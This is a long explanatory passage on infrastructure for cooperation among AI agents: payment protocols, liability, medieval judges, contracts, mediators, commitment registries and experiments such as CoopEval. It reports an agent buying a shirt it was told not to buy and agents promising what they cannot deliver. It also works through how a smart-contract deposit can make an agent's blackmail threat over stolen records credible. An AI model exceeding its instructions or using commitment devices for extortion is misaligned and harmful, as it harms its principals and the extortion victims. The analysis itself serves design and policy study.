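Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the founding contributors. The protocol only makes an agreement provable. It doesn't hold money, block a bad deal or make the agreement enforceable. If the translator promised a human proofreader and now denies it, the fingerprint proves the promise, but it can't show whether anyone proofread the translation.

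The protocol lets the parties choose the judge. A draft technical guide, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, suggests escrow for high-value commitments and reputation for long-term relationships. For many small trades, it recommends checking delivery before or around the time of payment, because resolving each dispute afterwards would cost too much. This is consistent with the cost of challenges, though the American Arbitration Association has a commercial interest in the larger disputes that remain.

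AP2's signed mandates and receipts can help settle disputes over permission and price, but not over whether the goods arrived or were of acceptable quality. Mao and colleagues describe AP2 as supporting escrow, but Hua, Peng and colleagues say it defines neither escrow nor dispute resolution. The second description fits AP2's purchase flow better, since no step in it holds the payment until delivery.

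### When an agent exceeds its authority

Accurate records may not show whether a user wanted a purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop can prove that the order came through the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records are correct, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a general permission that the user gave weeks earlier.

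AP2 can narrow this gap, because a shop that requires a mandate for each purchase would find none in this case. The gap remains if the user approves a mandate that doesn't match their wishes, for example because the agent drafted it badly and the user didn't read it closely. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would require certain agents to keep records of what they do for users and direct a US standards agency to work on ways to verify an agent's authority, but it would not expressly require companies to connect their separate records.

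The law is clearer about whether agents can make contracts than about who pays when they make bad ones. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is bound by what it authorised and by what its own conduct led others to believe it had authorised. If courts extend this rule to AI agents, the shop in the example could argue that the user's standing permission made the purchase look authorised. The user could answer that the shop should have asked for permission for this particular task.

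Businesses are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A principal that has to pay may want to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. According to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a firm that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, even if the agent had wrongly spent $50,000. Mao and colleagues point out that responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the makers of the agent's software and tools, and the business that uses the agent, so none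 of them has enough reason to invest in security. A provider that puts up a deposit to back specific promises avoids some of this uncertainty, because the payout doesn't depend on which company a court would blame.

### Judges without police

Merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs, in what is now France, also traded with strangers they could not easily sue. Traders came from many countries, made agreements, and then went home, beyond the reach of the fairs' courts. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a judge who cannot seize anyone's property could still keep such traders honest.

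In each round of the model, traders meet a new partner and play a prisoner's dilemma:

1. Before trading, each can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who paid the fee can appeal, at some further cost. The judge finds out what happened and may award damages.
4. The cheat can pay the damages or refuse. If it refuses, the judge adds its name to the list of unpaid judgments.

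Honest traders cheat anyone who did not consult the judge and anyone on the list of traders with unpaid damages. Everyone therefore has a reason to pay the judge's fee, which keeps the judge in business, and to pay any damages they owe.

For this to work in the data swap, the damages must be more than the 1 point an agent gains by cheating. Suppose they are 1.5 and consulting the judge costs 0.1. An agent in good standing then gets 1.9 points in each later round, and an agent on the list gets 1. If the chance of another round is *p*, staying off the list is worth 0.9*p*/(1 − *p*) points. A cheat would rather pay the damages than refuse if this is at least 1.5, which requires *p* to be at least 0.625. Appealing must also cost the victim less than the 1.5 it would receive. Using the judge raises the threshold for *p* from 0.5, its value when information was free, but traders now need only one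 list instead of everyone's history.

The model is better evidence about incentives than about medieval history. Historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the courts at the Champagne fairs relied heavily on the power of local rulers. The model also assumes that the judge always discovers the truth. If the judge sometimes errs, some honest traders have to pay damages, and the fair has the same difficulty as the translator with a deposit of 52.

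For AI agents, a list of unpaid judgments has an advantage over the ratings in a registry such as ERC-8004: fake reviewers cannot put a rival on it, because a name is added only after a judge has heard a case and the loser has refused to pay. To stop cheats from returning under new names, the list would have to identify the agents' principals or use pseudonyms that nobody can replace. An arbitration service that published such a list could give losers a reason to pay awards of a few dollars, even though no court would hear the case.

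## Contracts, mediators and commitment registries

Escrow suits trades in which one side pays the other. In the data swap, neither agent pays, and each needs assurance about what the other will do. A commitment can provide that, but some forms work much better than others.

Suppose A binds itself to send clean data whatever B does. B then gets 3 for sending junk and 2 for sending clean data, so it sends junk and A gets 0. This unilateral, unconditional commitment leaves A worse off than making no commitment. Tewolde and colleagues list such commitments among the devices that cannot resolve social dilemmas. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) similarly find that "disarmament", in which a player gives up some of its options in advance, improves the outcome of some games but cannot resolve every dilemma.

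A does better with a conditional commitment, such as "I will send clean data if you do, and junk if you don't". B now gets 2 if it sends clean data and 1 if it sends junk, so it sends clean data. The commitment is still unilateral, because B has promised nothing. But A's device has to observe B's choice before it acts, which is impossible if both agents send their data at the same moment. A mutual commitment avoids this problem by binding both agents or neither.

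### Contracts that change the payoffs

The two agents could sign a contract under which an agent that sends junk in return for clean data pays the other 1.5. If both send junk, the fines cancel out. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever B does. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the best choice, because an agent gains 1 by defecting. If the agents expect to catch only half of all defections, the fine has to be above 2.

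Both agents have reason to sign, since they get 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it. If they reason correctly, neither pays the fine. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the same fine in a game with the same incentives. In its design, any agent can veto a contract, and an agent that has signed can still defect if it accepts the fine.

Payments also make agreements possible when only one side wants the result. In one of Christoffersen and colleagues' games, an ambulance is stuck behind cars that are approaching a merge. Each moment of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. Drivers who care only about their own journeys would not agree to give way for nothing, because they would lose by it. They would agree in return for a payment larger than their loss, and the ambulance could make that payment and still come out well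 ahead.

A fine requires somebody to establish who defected. Willis and colleagues study a contract that avoids this, in which each agent hands over a fixed share of its earnings to the others. In the data swap, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2. Cooperating becomes the best choice once each agent hands over more than a third of its payoff, because the agent then bears less of the cost and gets back some of the benefit. The agents need no record of who sent what, but they need honest accounts of what each gained, and an outsider would struggle to measure what a data set is worth to a firm. The required share can also grow with the size of the group, and in some of the games that Willis and colleagues analyse, agents would have to share almost everything they earn.

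### Why both sides should have to accept

An agent might offer to pay for cooperation without requiring a similar offer in return. Suppose only A makes an offer, committing to pay B 1.1 for clean data. Sending clean data costs B only 1, so B sends it. A sends junk, because its own offer does nothing to discourage that. A ends with 1.9 and B with 1.1. Each gets more than the 1 it would get if both sent junk, but their total is 3, compared with 4 if both sent clean data.

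If B can make offers too, each agent will design its offers to pull the outcome in its favour. Tewolde and colleagues report that Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that unilateral commitments to side payments fail to bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when both players can make them. Promising a gift afterwards doesn't help either, because an agent that already has the clean data has no reason to hand over the gift.

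Later researchers therefore made contracts take effect only once the players accept them. This combines many possible offers into one package. A agrees to pay a fine for sending junk only if B agrees to the same fine, so neither can be bound alone. An agent that rejects the package goes back to a game in which it can expect a payoff of 1.

### Mediators that act for both agents

A mediator doesn't need to move money. For example, two agents might each choose between sending their own data and delegating to a mediator. The mediator announces that it will send clean data on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and junk on behalf of any agent that delegates alone.

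| | B delegates | B sends clean data | B sends junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A sends clean data** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A sends junk** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 otherwise. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator sends junk for A, so A gets what it would have gotten by sending junk itself. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than sending junk, and it is better when B also delegates.

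Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though, because an agent that expects the other to send junk gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. The contract with a fine of 1.5 removes that equilibrium once both agents have signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues mention the example of a navigation app, which can act as a mediator by jointly planning routes for all the drivers who let it choose. This works because the drivers follow its directions. In the data swap, both agents would have to give the mediator their files. If A can hand over junk labelled as clean data, the mediator needs a way to inspect it, just as an escrow service needs a judge.

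### Programs that read each other

Agents can also cooperate without a third party if each submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. The simplest such program sends clean data only to an exact copy of itself. This idea is older than Tennenholtz's 2004 account of program equilibrium, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

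Cooperation that requires exact copies is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to a copy's code, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the original program defect against the edited copy. Two firms whose programmers worked separately would almost never cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical proof instead of comparing code. Its programs can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of this type called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot cooperates if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and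 otherwise it defects.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided that the maximum proof length is large enough. This is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and this circularity might be expected to make both searches fail and both copies defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a certain statement is provable in the system, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by the theorem a proof of the statement exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length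 extends the argument to programs that cannot search forever.

These programs require openness that companies rarely offer. Duclaux and colleagues also consider partial transparency, in which a program gets only some information about its opponent, for example that both come from the same family of models. With no information, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments with simple programs, more transparency led to more cooperation. But it is harder to prove things about a language model than about a short program, so in practice the readable code would probably belong to a small sub-agent that carries out one deal.

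*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a more practical use of proofs, in which an outside checker examines each action without having to understand the agent. In its example, an agent arranging a trip may spend at most 2,000, share personal details only with the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. The agent must attach a proof to each booking request showing that it follows these rules. The checker carries out the booking only if the proof is correct, and otherwise returns the reason for refusing. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small and simple even if the agent is not. The guarantee covers only what the rules can express, and it relies on accurate data, so a bad hotel that bought its rating could still pass the check.

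### What theorists have proved

Several theorems cover much wider classes of games than the data swap. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed mediators in 2009, and Adam Kalai and colleagues analysed conditional commitments in 2010. Two newer theorems use subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium in which no player could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats.

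| Work | Device | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monderer and Tennenholtz | Mediators | In several classes of games, cooperation is stable even if groups of players can deviate together | The mediator reliably follows its announced rule |
| Kalai and colleagues | Conditional commitments | In two-player games, some equilibrium reaches any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself | The devices reliably carry out commitments that depend on each other |
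| Christoffersen and colleagues | Contracts with payments | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff | Agents see all states and actions, one agent proposes, and payments are certain |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation | If everyone prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can reach it | Players know the game, and for repetition and reputation, another round is likely enough |

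Tewolde and colleagues' theorem uses the same argument for each device. The players agree on a better outcome and fall back on the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. A mediator implements this by cooperating only when every player has delegated to it, and a contract does so by making any player that deviates pay the others more than it could gain. The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium, so agents may still need a way to settle on the good one.

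Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result, which rules out bad equilibria. Their theorem covers Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their actions change the situation they face next. One agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. They reject anything that leaves them worse off than having no contract, so the most the proposer can get is the largest possible total payoff minus what the others would get without a contract. Some contract gives the proposer exactly that amount by making everyone act in the way that maximises the total, so a selfish proposer chooses it.

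By the same reasoning, the proposer gets the whole gain. In the data swap, the highest total is 4. A can propose the fine of 1.5 and require B to pay a signing fee of 1. A then ends with 3 and B with 1, which is what B could expect without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. Letting several agents propose doesn't solve the problem, because an agent might then act wastefully early in the game to strengthen its position before another agent makes an offer. A designer could cap the payments, but this might rule out some of the contracts that maximise the total.

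Each theorem assumes enforcement. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, an agent cannot break a contract, because the fine changes its payoff automatically. Real agents need something that holds the money, establishes what happened and keeps a reliable record of what they agreed to.

### What a commitment registry has to do

A commitment registry would keep that record where other agents can read it before they act. The first design question is what to write down. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses a definition from earlier research on multi-agent systems, with six parts that could serve as the fields of an entry. In the data swap, A's entry might look like this:

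| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Debtor | Agent A, acting for firm A |
| Creditor | Agent B, acting for firm B |
| Condition | B registers the matching promise by noon |
| Action | Send a data set that passes an agreed quality test |
| Release | B may cancel A's obligation |
| Time window | Between noon and 6 p.m. |

A registry would have to do five things with such entries.

A registry entry that records an agent's promise needs a signature showing that the agent had authority to make it. It would also help to check that the agent can keep the promise. *Empty Commitments* examines agents that promise what they cannot deliver, such as an assistant that offers to report back tomorrow although it runs only when its user writes to it.

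A commitment registry should time-stamp each promise so that agents can tell which promises were in force when they acted, and so that nobody can backdate one. The timing of conditional promises can also cause deadlock. If A promises to send its data after B has sent, and B promises to send after A has, neither sends. The registry can avoid this by activating both promises at once, if each agent instead promises to be bound as soon as the other is.

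**Conditions must be checkable.** "Clean data" is too vague for software to judge, so the entry has to name a test or a person who will decide. It must also be clear which version of a deal somebody checked. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a case in which a buyer's agent discusses a substitute part with a supplier, and agents responsible for logistics and compliance may join in. If the supplier changes its proposal after the compliance check, the check may no longer cover the part the buyer orders. The firm can end up with a commitment that nobody properly approved, even if every agent completed its own task correctly.

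A registry can prevent an agent from making contradictory promises, such as promising two buyers exclusive use of its data or pledging the same deposit to both. But it can refuse the second promise only if it has a record of the first. The adapter in Kiko, the protocol system described earlier, blocks contradictions among the messages one agent sends and receives, but it would not detect a promise made elsewhere. A single registry for all promises would, but firms may not want their competitors to read their contracts. Confidentiality also limits what the parties can put in the shared record in *From Conversations to Commitments*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cryptographic certificates that could help with part of this problem. For example, an agent could prove that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance.

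**Commitments should be revocable under limited conditions.** A promise is worthless if the agent that made it can cancel it at will, but if nobody can cancel it, a typing error or a hijacked agent could bind a firm to a ruinous deal. The usual compromise is to let the party owed the promise release the agent that made it, and to add an expiry date and a short cancellation period.

### How much of this exists

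Smart contracts and ordinary contract law each supply part of what a registry needs.

| Function | Smart contracts | Contract law |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Public and hard to alter | Often scattered among private files |
| Time-stamp | Automatic | Depends on the evidence |
| Checkable conditions | Only facts that software can read | Judges can interpret vague terms, slowly |
| Contradictory promises | Blocks double use of money it holds | Usually compensates the victim afterwards |
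| Revocation | Only if the code allows it | By agreement, or for reasons such as fraud or duress |

With existing technology, an agent can write a smart contract that pays another agent under stated conditions, and the other agent can read the code before relying on it. The main limit is that a blockchain has no direct access to information about the outside world, so a promise about the condition of a building needs a trustworthy source to report that condition.

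The law also offers a precedent for catching contradictory promises. Many countries keep public registers of loans secured on business equipment, so a lender can check whether a borrower has already pledged the same machine to someone else. These registers cover only certain kinds of property, and their users don't have to disclose all their other promises.

Assurance contracts help when an agreement needs many participants. Each person's pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge too, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter. Suppose ten firms would each gain 8 from a security fix that costs 50. Each firm's agent could pledge 5 on condition that all ten do. Pledging is safe because an agent that pledges either gains 3 or pays nothing, while one that refuses stops the project and gains nothing.

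If the threshold is eight pledges of 6.25, an agent that expects eight others to pledge can refuse and still get the fix for free. Requiring all ten agents to pledge removes this temptation, but then one stubborn or broken agent can stop the project. An assurance contract also covers only one project, so it doesn't show whether a participant has pledged the same money elsewhere.

Some systems built for agents come closer to a registry. The Legal Context Protocol can prove which terms two agents agreed on, though each side keeps its own copy and nobody checks for contradictions. *From Conversations to Commitments* describes another protocol, MPAC, which requires agents with different owners to declare what they intend to do before acting on shared data, and records conflicts between them. The paper still treats linking proposals, checks, authorisations and outcomes across organisations as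 an unsolved problem. It is unclear whether any registry for agents yet performs all five functions, and companies could be running private ones.

### The same device can enforce a threat

Promises and threats both need a commitment device because, when the time comes to act, the agent would rather not. A seller that has already been paid would rather not do the work, and a blackmailer whose victim has refused to pay would usually rather avoid the risk of carrying out the threat. A device that penalizes backing out works equally well for promises and threats.

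Suppose agent A has stolen a firm's customer records and demands 6 for keeping them secret. If A published them, the firm would lose 10, and A would lose 1 because the police would have more evidence. If A has no commitment device, the firm can refuse, because A would then only lose by publishing.

Now A locks 20 in a smart contract that returns the money only if the firm has paid or the records are public by noon. If the firm refuses, A can publish and lose 1, or keep quiet and lose 20. The firm can predict that A will publish, so it pays 6 to avoid losing 10. A gets its 20 back, the records stay private, and the only visible result is a payment made on time.

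Devices that enforce promises can also help blackmailers. Ransomware victims, for example, are more willing to pay if the attacker can guarantee to restore their files. The right to reject a contract offers limited protection, because a threat can make rejection worse. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, B accepts any contract that leaves it no worse off than having none. If A can credibly threaten to reduce the payoff B gets without a contract from 1 to −5, B will accept a contract that leaves it with −5.

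Commitments can also do harm when nobody intends extortion. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units, and each can bind itself to accept no less than 8. The first to do so gets 8, because the other prefers 2 to nothing. So both hurry to commit, and if each commits before seeing the other's commitment, they both get nothing. A time-stamped registry would establish who committed first, but it would also reward agents for committing before they have thought it through.

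A device that carries out a threat automatically can do so by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. The system was meant to deter an attack, but the less anyone could interfere with it, the worse a false alarm would have been.

#### Limiting what agents may commit to

Hammond and colleagues accept that nobody can fully separate good uses of commitment from bad ones. They first propose restricting where agents may use commitment devices and for what purposes. They want people to stay involved in high-stakes decisions, as American legislators have proposed for nuclear weapons, and they suggest research on commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

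Restrictions are easiest to apply to a registry whose operator can refuse entries. An open blockchain has no such operator. Even an operator would often struggle to recognise a threat. A's smart contract returns a deposit if a certain file is public by noon, and a newspaper might use the same terms to guarantee that a report will appear on time. The difference lies in what the file contains and who will suffer, neither of which appears in the code. Courts can investigate both and generally refuse to enforce agreements made under duress, but only after a victim has complained.

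The operator also cannot ban all threats, because useful agreements contain them. The fine of 1.5 in the data swap is a threat to punish whoever defects. A firm can defend itself by committing in advance never to pay blackmailers. This deters A only if A learns of the commitment before stealing the records, so a public registry would help. If A has already committed to carrying out its threat, however, neither side backs down, and the firm loses 10 while A loses 1.

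Human involvement has a similar drawback. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before it makes an irreversible or high-value commitment. This would prevent many mistakes, but it would not stop a principal who wants to make threats. Letting a person cancel the commitment later would make both threats and promises less credible, which gives people a reason to remove themselves from the process. People may also fail to intervene when they can. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead.

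#### Relying on norms and reputation

The second reply is to build trust through norms, reputation and liability, which may make special commitment devices unnecessary. Hammond and colleagues expect these to favour cooperation over coercion. An agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it has to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment. An agent that keeps its promises doesn't face these obstacles, because its partners want to deal with it again.

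How much this helps depends on how much A loses by carrying out the threat. A loses only 1 by publishing the records. If doing so once convinces twenty later victims to pay 6 each, A gains 120 for that loss of 1. Reputation discourages threats that would do serious harm to the agent carrying them out, such as a trade boycott that hurts both sides, much more than it discourages the release of stolen files.

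It also matters whether anyone can punish the agent. A blackmailer needs a recognisable name so that victims will believe its threats, but the name doesn't have to lead to a person. An open registry such as ERC-8004 could therefore suit a blackmailer quite well. If the name leads to a firm that victims can sue, the registry's record becomes evidence against the firm. The second reply is therefore convincing when identity is tied to legal responsibility, but weak when agents can build reputations under pseudonyms.

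#### Letting the creditor cancel

A registry could use the release field to filter out threats without anyone having to interpret the entries. It would accept only commitments with a named creditor, who can cancel them at any time. The creditor of a promise wants the promised action and has no reason to cancel. If A registers a threat with the firm as creditor, the firm cancels it at once.

A could name an accomplice as creditor and agree to pay the accomplice 20 if A fails to publish. But once the firm has refused to pay, publishing would cost A 1 and the accomplice would gain nothing from it. A could offer the accomplice 0.5 to cancel the commitment, and both would be better off. A firm that foresees this has less reason to pay. The rule therefore weakens threats much more than promises. It also fits the Foundation's preference for commitments that bind each side only if the other is also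 bound.

The filter fails if the accomplice wants the firm to suffer or values a reputation for never cancelling. A can also bypass the registry by locking its 20 in a smart contract that nobody can cancel.

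## Experiments that keep the models fixed and change the rules

Theorems about contracts and mediators show only that agents could cooperate. To find out whether they will, researchers can give the same models the same game under different rules. If cooperation rises, the rules must be responsible, because the models have not become more skilful. These experiments test the first two premises of the argument for infrastructure, that many failures to cooperate come from the agents' situation and that infrastructure changes that situation.

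Researchers usually introduce a new rule to a language model by changing the text it is given. If that text describes a contract, the model may cooperate because cheating now loses points, or because the mention of a contract itself prompts cooperation. A careful experiment therefore includes a version that changes the text but keeps the payoffs the same.

### Four games under four kinds of mechanism

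Tewolde and colleagues describe CoopEval as the first study to compare several mechanisms for cooperation between AI agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All six had instructions to maximise their own points. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and left out the games' usual names, so that the models could not simply recall a famous answer. The models played four social dilemmas:

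- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the data swap.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it in a pot. The pot grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a player who contributes 1 point gets back only 0.5 of it.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. Both earn the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 more and the dearer one 2 less. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.
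- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and could see each new partner's recent record. A second version also showed the records of those partners' earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players then voted on which one to use. Any player could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

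In the table, 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows the averages that Tewolde and colleagues report, and the other columns show their results for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
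| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Repetition, mediation and contracts beat the baseline by a wide margin in every game, which is good evidence that rules alone can change how much models cooperate. The order of the top mechanisms is much less certain, and a different choice of games could easily have changed it. Contracts led mediation by 0.40 in the public goods game, but the two were within 0.05 in the other three games, and repetition did best in the trust game.

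Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the result for any one combination means little. The averages are more reliable because they draw on more than 50,000 decisions.

GPT-5.2 classified the reasons that the models gave for their choices. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons were the model's own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. This suggests that the models responded to the incentives and not just to cooperative-sounding text, though a model's stated reasons may not determine its choice.

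### Simulated selection

People who use agents will probably switch to the ones that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with a population split equally among the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more than average gained share and the others lost it. The average payoff rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1.00 under mediation and contracts. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02, as selection removed the models that still sometimes cooperated. They did not run the simulation for reputation, because the calculation needs fixed pairings and partners change under that mechanism.

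This is encouraging, because competition between agents could have reduced cooperation under the mechanisms, as it did without them. But the simulation changes which models are playing, so the rise from 0.80 to 1.00 under contracts comes from both the rules and selection. The simulation also reuses the payoffs from the original games, including any luck in the three repeats. It starts with equal shares of six models, and a population that began with mostly defectors might not recover, since universal defection remains an equilibrium under these mechanisms.

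### Why mechanisms that are equal in theory differ in practice

All four kinds of mechanism can, in theory, make full cooperation an equilibrium in these games. But the agents still have to find that equilibrium, and some mechanisms make this much easier.

Once a good contract is in force, a player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the others do, so the choice takes little reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the models' proposals had this property, and in the public goods game 94% did. Because the players voted on the proposals, one good proposal was enough for the whole group.

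The models had more trouble with mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, but a smaller share did in the other two games. The weaker models also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. This explains why contracts did better than mediation among the original six models but not after selection.

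Repeating a game leads to cooperation only if some player starts by cooperating. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, several models defected in the first round.

Reputation has the same difficulty, and it can also make fair punishment look like cheating. If an agent defects against a known cheat, its next partner sees a defection on its record and can tell why only by looking up whom the agent was facing. In theory, then, the longer records should help, but in CoopEval they lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23. The models defected against 80 to 100% of partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

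Some results don't fit the theory. Shorter records improved cooperation under reputation, perhaps because models handle long histories badly. Lowering the chance of another round also improved cooperation, although it gives an agent less to lose from a bad reputation. Designers therefore can't assume that a reputation system will work on language models just because a theorem shows that rational players could use it.

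### Human traders with and without records

People also cooperate less under reputation than in lasting relationships. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004), 144 students traded for 30 rounds. A buyer could send a seller 35 cents for an item worth 50 cents to the buyer. The seller could then ship it, at a cost of 20 cents, or just keep the money.

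The students traded in one of three markets. In the first, they met strangers with no information about them. In the second, they met strangers, but buyers could see whether the seller had shipped in the past. In the third, the same two people traded throughout. Buyers sent money to strangers without records 37% of the time, to strangers with records 56%, and to a lasting partner 83%. The share of possible trades that both sides completed was 2.8 times as high with records as without them, and 1.8 times as high with lasting partners as with records.

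With only three sessions per market, the evidence that records made buyers more willing to pay is fairly weak (p = 0.08). The evidence that records helped more trades succeed is stronger. *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004), from the same line of work, concludes that sellers' honesty is not enough to sustain trade without a feedback system.

Many game-theoretic models predict equal trust in the two markets, because a buyer who can consult a public record knows as much about a seller as a lasting partner would. Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to who benefits from trust. A buyer who tries a new seller finds out whether that seller is honest. Lasting partners keep the benefit of that test for themselves, but in the market with a public record, mostly later buyers use the information. Trying a new seller there left a buyer with 31 cents on average, compared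 with 35 cents for not buying, so each buyer was better off if someone else went first.

This may be part of the reason reputation did so poorly in CoopEval, where an agent that gave a partner the benefit of the doubt would probably not meet that partner in the next round. But the models' odd response to good records suggests that the models themselves are also part of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues cite another experiment in which people gave *more* when the return came indirectly, so the human evidence is mixed.

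### Contracts that agents learn or write

Earlier experiments with contracts used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with no skill and learns by trial and error from a reward. Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight such agents on five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if an agent removes waste from a nearby river. Removing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract lets the agents that eat apples give points to another agent for each piece of waste it removes.

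In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts did about as well as a single controller that made every agent's choices for the good of the group. Agents trained separately did far worse, and so did agents that could give each other some of their reward without having committed to it. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, standard training methods were not enough, because the agents had not yet learned what a contract was worth when they had to choose one. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts and then letting them propose their own. Contracts didn't help in a harvesting game with only two agents, where there was so much food that selfish agents did best.

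These experiments kept the learning method fixed, but agents trained with contracts learned different skills from agents trained without them. The results therefore support the claim that contracts resolve social dilemmas, but they don't show that contracts can do so without changing the model. The researchers also wrote a contract template for each game, so the agents chose only a number, such as the payment for each piece of waste.

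Language models can write the terms themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested six models on a board game in which each player needs coloured chips to cross coloured squares. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often have to help each other. In one version, a player can promise to pay for the other's later moves and then break the promise. The researchers compared such arrangements with three kinds of contract:

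- A list of squares and payments, which software carries out. A player who has promised a chip and no longer has it scores zero for the whole game.
- The negotiation itself, in ordinary language. Before each move, a separate judge model reads it and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- A transfer of points at the end of the game, which software also carries out.

The models did badly on boards where only one player needed help, since the other had little reason to give it. A transfer of points can solve this by letting the weaker player give the other some of its winnings in return for help. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve on ordinary trading, and that the judge was highly accurate. Their game is closer to a real negotiation than CoopEval's games, because the agents have to agree on what to exchange and then decide whether to keep their word. But each model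 played only against a copy of itself, and companies' agents will often have to negotiate with agents built on other models.

### Sanctions that agents control

In CoopEval, software carries out a contract's penalties. In many human groups, members have to punish cheats themselves and lose something by doing so. This creates a second social dilemma, because everyone benefits if cheats expect punishment, but each member would prefer that someone else do the punishing.

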